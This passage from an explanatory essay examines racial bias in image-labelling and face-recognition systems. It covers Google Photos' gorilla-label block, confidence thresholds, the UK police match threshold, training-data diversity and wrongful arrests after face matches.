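Showing that the software can recognise the animal but has been blocked from naming it requires further evidence. The New York Times gave photos of apes to Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures. Lens did not name the gorilla but returned photos of other gorillas. In a 2019 post on Apple's support forum, *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, an iPhone owner reported that a search for "monkey" found nothing, while a search for "animals" included the monkeys. Apple declined to comment on the 2023 test, so its block is unconfirmed, though the evidence for it is strong. OneDrive could not find any animals, so its empty results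 are not evidence of a block.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier still confuses people with apes. According to The New York Times, Google worked on the technology behind the scenes but never let users judge the result. In the imaginary photo system, blocking the label "gorilla" would spare ten Black people an insult, but the software would still fail to recognise them as people, so a search for "person" would miss their photos. The block also covers only the product that has it, and WIRED reported that Google still allowed some of its other systems to publicly detect gorillas.

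A block on apes does not cover other animals. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late pet. The results included a portrait of his late Ghanaian grandmother. Damien attributes the mistake to her dark skin, which he had deliberately emphasised in editing. He may be right, but one photo is not enough to separate the effect of her skin from that of the pose, the headscarf or the editing, and the app did not make the mistake with his other pictures of her. He found no way to correct the result or report it to Apple, so the portrait will keep appearing unless he deletes it. Blocking "dog" as well would be impractical because people search for dogs so often.

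Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether Google Photos still blocks searches for gorillas. Museum of Failure's undated *Google PHOTOS* asserts that the block was still there nearly a decade later but describes no test. A new test would have to cover both the classic search and Ask Photos, because a block in one does not guarantee a block in the other. Ask Photos uses Gemini, Google's language model, to answer complex requests, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. After users complained, Google promised a switch back to the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

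Language models also make suppression harder because they write sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A filter can catch the word "gorilla" but may miss "a large ape resting its head". These models can still mistake people for apes. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, Mithila (2026) rotated a portrait of an elderly man and asked Google's Gemma-3 to describe it. The model described him as a monkey and then as a gorilla.

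### Whether the block was worth it

Google's reason for the block has changed. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, the company acknowledged in 2018 that the terms would stay blocked until it had solved the problem. In 2023, a spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm", a reason that could justify a permanent block.

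Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She compared how often anyone needs to label a gorilla with the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. Her comparison applies the cost rule described earlier. The imaginary system labels 970 gorillas correctly for every ten Black people it labels as gorillas, so removing the label gives up 97 correct labels for each insult it prevents. Few people would think that 97 successful gorilla searches make up for one such insult. A developer who considered only aggregate accuracy would keep the label, because accuracy would fall from 97.000% to 96.903% if the photos went unlabelled.

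The computer scientist Vicente Ordóñez was more worried about what the block implies for other uses of the software, and asked how people can trust it there if companies cannot solve this problem. Similar technology helps to steer cars and identify suspects, and the maker of a self-driving car cannot drop the label "pedestrian" just because the software sometimes gets it wrong. Ordóñez also speculated that Google's and Apple's software could by then tell people from apes, but that the companies feared for their reputations if the feature failed again.

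Mitchell's and Ordóñez's arguments are compatible. Mitchell is right that one label in a photo album is worth very little compared with the harm. But blocking the label gives no reason to trust the classifier, and a company that uses the same classifier for something more serious still has to test it.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell (2023) raise a different objection in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They criticise "levelling down", in which a developer makes groups equal by making some or all of them worse off. If a cancer test catches 90% of cases among white patients and 70% among Black patients, for example, a developer could equalise the two rates by missing more cancers in white patients. They object above all to cases like this, where one group's loss brings no gain to another.

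Blocking the gorilla label resembles levelling down, because every user loses the ability to search for gorillas and the app recognises Black people no better than before. But Black people do benefit, because the app can no longer insult them with that label. The levelling-down objection is therefore weak if blocking the label was the only way to prevent the insult in 2015. It is much stronger if Ordóñez is right that Google could now restore the label safely, because users would then be losing a feature mainly to protect the company's reputation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the block was necessary in 2015 or is still necessary now.

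Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require a system to reach an acceptable level of performance for every group. Google could adopt a version of this for the blocked label by publishing the highest error rate it would accept for any group and restoring the label once a test had ruled out a higher rate. If the limit were one in a million, the test would need about 3 million independent photos of Black people without an error, according to the rule of three. To gather this evidence while keeping the label hidden, Google could run the classifier on photos from consenting users and have reviewers check each picture that would have received the label.

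### Requiring more confidence

A developer who wants to keep a label can instead raise its confidence threshold, so that the label appears only when the software gives it a high probability. Google apologised and did this for the label "gun" after a 2020 test by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch. Kayser-Bril recounts that Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as a "gun", but the label changed to "tool" when the testers put a light overlay on the same hand.

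The higher threshold can hide the difference in treatment without reducing it. Suppose the software gives "gun" a probability of 70% for the dark hand and 40% for the light one. With a threshold of 50%, only the dark hand gets the label, and with a threshold of 90% neither does. The model's probabilities are unchanged, so another photo in which it gives the dark hand 92% would still get the label. The software would also stop labelling real guns to which it gives between 50% and 90%. That trade-off is sensible in a photo library but could be dangerous in a security camera. An outsider checking such a repair therefore needs new pairs of photos showing harmless objects in dark and light hands, as well as photos of real guns in both.

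Kayser-Bril's later tests found a similar problem with other labels. He started with two versions of a cartoon character, one with darker skin than the other. An iPhone had labelled both "People", but had added "Animal" only to the darker version. Google's service gave both versions labels such as "Human Body", but added "Mammals" only to the darker one. When he put a dark overlay on the skin of other cartoon characters, Google's service labelled most of them as animals instead of humans. A Google director called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating.

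The pairs show that skin colour affected the labels for these images, but Kayser-Bril tested only a few cartoons and gave no counts, so the pairs cannot show how often this happens with photographs. He infers that Google had not addressed the root cause, which seems likely because the stricter threshold applied to one label and the same pattern appeared with another. But he concedes that nobody can identify the exact causes without an independent audit.

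### The match threshold in UK police searches

A dispute over UK police searches shows how much a threshold can matter. Software can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photos and return possible matches. Police and other agencies run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test by the National Physical Laboratory.

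The laboratory measured how often a search returned somebody when the right person was not in the database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower threshold, this false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, reaching 9.9% for Black women. At these rates, 1,000 such searches would return an innocent person about 55 times for Black people and less than once for white people.

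Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, found in internal documents that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

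At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a result to 3,500. The results counted in the documents are only possible matches, which may be the wrong person. But the laboratory's figures suggest that most of the lost results were genuine, so the police complaint had some substance. Even if nobody the police searched for was in the database, and every search had the false positive rate for Black women, false matches would account for only about 10 of the 56 percentage points.

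This estimate assumes that police searches resemble the laboratory's. False matches generally become more common with poorer images and larger databases. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold the system was using. The forces could have settled the question by sampling the matches that the higher threshold removed and checking how many had led to the right person. Counting leads alone ignores the innocent people among them. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

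The Home Office relied on people to catch the errors that the lower threshold let through. According to the *Summary*, a trained operator and an investigating officer must both inspect every match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to corroborate it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reports that officers also searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on matches. But the lower threshold sends these officers more wrong matches of Black and Asian people, so careless checking will harm those groups most.

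Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing, because the public cannot search a police database. Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of a parliamentary answer, states that ministers knew of the bias from October 2024. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The national data regulator, the ICO, had not known either, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office said at the time that it had acted on the findings, which was true of its plans for new software. The brief increase in the threshold became public only because reporters saw internal documents.

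The remaining remedy is better software. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available. A marketing manager at the company said later versions had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim would be easy to test.

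The Home Office has chosen a program from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at certain thresholds, the laboratory found the program returned the right person in 100% of searches and a wrong one in 0%, for every group. This is much better than the older program's result, but a measured rate of 0% should be given with an upper limit because the true rate may be higher. If the test included 1,000 searches for people in one group who were not in the database, the true rate for that group could be as high as 0.3%, and 10,000 such searches a month could still return about 30 innocent people.

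Equal error rates would not guarantee equal harm either, because police do not search for everyone equally often. In a different use of the technology, South Wales officers scan the faces of people they meet. Bot Mutiny reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned in 2025 but about 7% of the population. Even if the error rate were the same for everyone, a member of a minority would be about four times as likely as anyone else to be falsely matched.

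### More varied data and wider testing

Collecting more varied training data is the most direct way to try to remove an error, since a better classifier would make the block or the higher threshold unnecessary. The Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its images, but he gave no error rates.

*Image equity* (Koenigsberger, 2021), a post on Google's blog, describes part of this work. For the Pixel 6 phone's camera, Google added many more portraits of people of colour to its training data and asked photographers known for such portraits to judge the results. It retrained its face detection software on more varied people and lighting, and changed how the camera handles exposure, colour balance, blur and stray light. These changes concern how photos look, not how software labels them, but they could reduce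 labelling errors indirectly, because Google Photos may have given animal labels to people whose faces it failed to detect. The post's only measure of success is that Google's own partners rated the phone best in a survey comparing leading phone cameras, which is little evidence about rare errors.

Collecting more diverse data can itself do harm. In 2019, Google hired contractors to scan faces because it wanted more dark-skinned people in the data for a face-recognition feature on Android phones. The contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students, and Google executives called this "very disturbing", according to The New York Times. The project was supposed to make the product fairer to dark-skinned users, but it put part of the burden on people who were in a poor position to refuse. A developer that reports diversifying its data should also say how it recruited people, what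 it paid them and what they agreed to.

Retraining can also fix a fault with surprisingly little data. Mithila, who had tested Gemma-3, also trained another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 24 samples that included rotated images. LLaVA then described pictures consistently at every angle tested. This is encouraging for faults with a known, simple trigger. But Gemma-3 was the model that had called the man a gorilla, so the experiment does not show that its error is gone. Rotation is also easy to reproduce in training, whereas nobody has established exactly what triggered Google's error in 2015.

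Google's Nest camera may be the best example of a company fixing an error before customers saw it, though the only evidence is one anonymous account. Customers cannot confirm such a fix because they never had the faulty version. For a released product, the developer could run the old and fixed models on the same new photos and publish how many errors each makes in every group.

### Withdrawal and denial

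In 2021, Facebook switched off its whole topic recommendation feature after an error much like Google's. People who had watched a newspaper's video featuring Black men saw an automatic prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "primates". Facebook apologised and called the error unacceptable. Switching off the feature stops it from repeating the error in public, but the company may still use the same classifier elsewhere, for instance to decide which videos to show next, where users would not see a mistaken label. Facebook did not publish how often the software gave this label to videos of Black people or of white people, so the prompt is evidence of a racist result but not of a difference in rates.

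A company can also maintain that its system worked. In October 2025, software that searches school security footage for weapons flagged a teenager's crisp packet as a gun at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with their guns drawn and handcuffed him. The school district's safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported it to the school's police officer. Omnilert, which makes the software, expressed regret but said the process had functioned as intended, since the software is meant to pass possible threats to people for a quick check.

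Omnilert's defence is partly right, because a detector that never raised a false alarm would miss many real guns, and the reviewers did catch the mistake. But the false alarm still led armed police to a child, so the safeguard as a whole failed. Omnilert and the school district should judge it by what happens after false alarms, including how quickly a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. The teenager is Black, and some people suspected that his race played a part. One alert can't show that it did, but someone could test this by filming students with different skin tones holding the same packet in the same way.

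Another way to play down errors is to choose a large denominator. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a live face recognition trial that led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. That is about one error per 153,000 faces. But if each correct alert led to one arrest, there were 131 alerts, and about 7% of them were wrong. The second figure matters more to an officer who has just received an alert. A civil liberties group disputed how the police had calculated their error rate.

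### Wrongful arrests after face matches

When police arrest the wrong person after a face match, a court or a city usually responds, rather than the software's developer. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after a face search matched his old driving-licence photo to security footage. In 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules that bar its police from arresting anyone based on a face search alone, or on a search followed only by a photo line-up.

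The rule about line-ups matters because a line-up can seem to confirm a match without adding independent evidence. The software picks the person in the database who looks most like the thief. A witness who sees that person's photo among five others may choose it because of the same resemblance, even if the thief is not in the line-up. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as a phone record or a receipt, would be better.

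Such arrests have continued. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years. The man in that case is suing several law enforcement agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) reports that her complaint alleges the police treated a face match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no other evidence.

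A rule against relying on a face match alone does not always prevent wrongful arrests. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His complaint says that police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy of treating face matches only as leads. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss his case. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and held that the detective was not immune from the lawsuit at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not establish what the detective did, but it gives officers a personal reason to look for other evidence, which a department's policy may not.

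Training matters for the same reason. Burt (2026) explains in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the liability of the police in Reno, Nevada, in another such lawsuit depends on how they trained their officers to use face matches.

None of these lawsuits is enough by itself to show that race caused a false match. Williams is Black, and in the UK tests at least one widely used program made far more false matches for Black people at some settings. But other programs may behave differently, and even an unbiased program would sometimes match the wrong Black man. A fair comparison would require knowing how many searches police ran for each group and how many of those led to the arrest of an innocent person. US police do not publish these figures nationally.

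UK police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database by November 2025, after more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of face searches, so a person could become a suspect without learning why. The government promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The watchdog could find wrongful suspicions that never led to a complaint if the law required police to record every search, what the officer did with the result and whether the match was correct.
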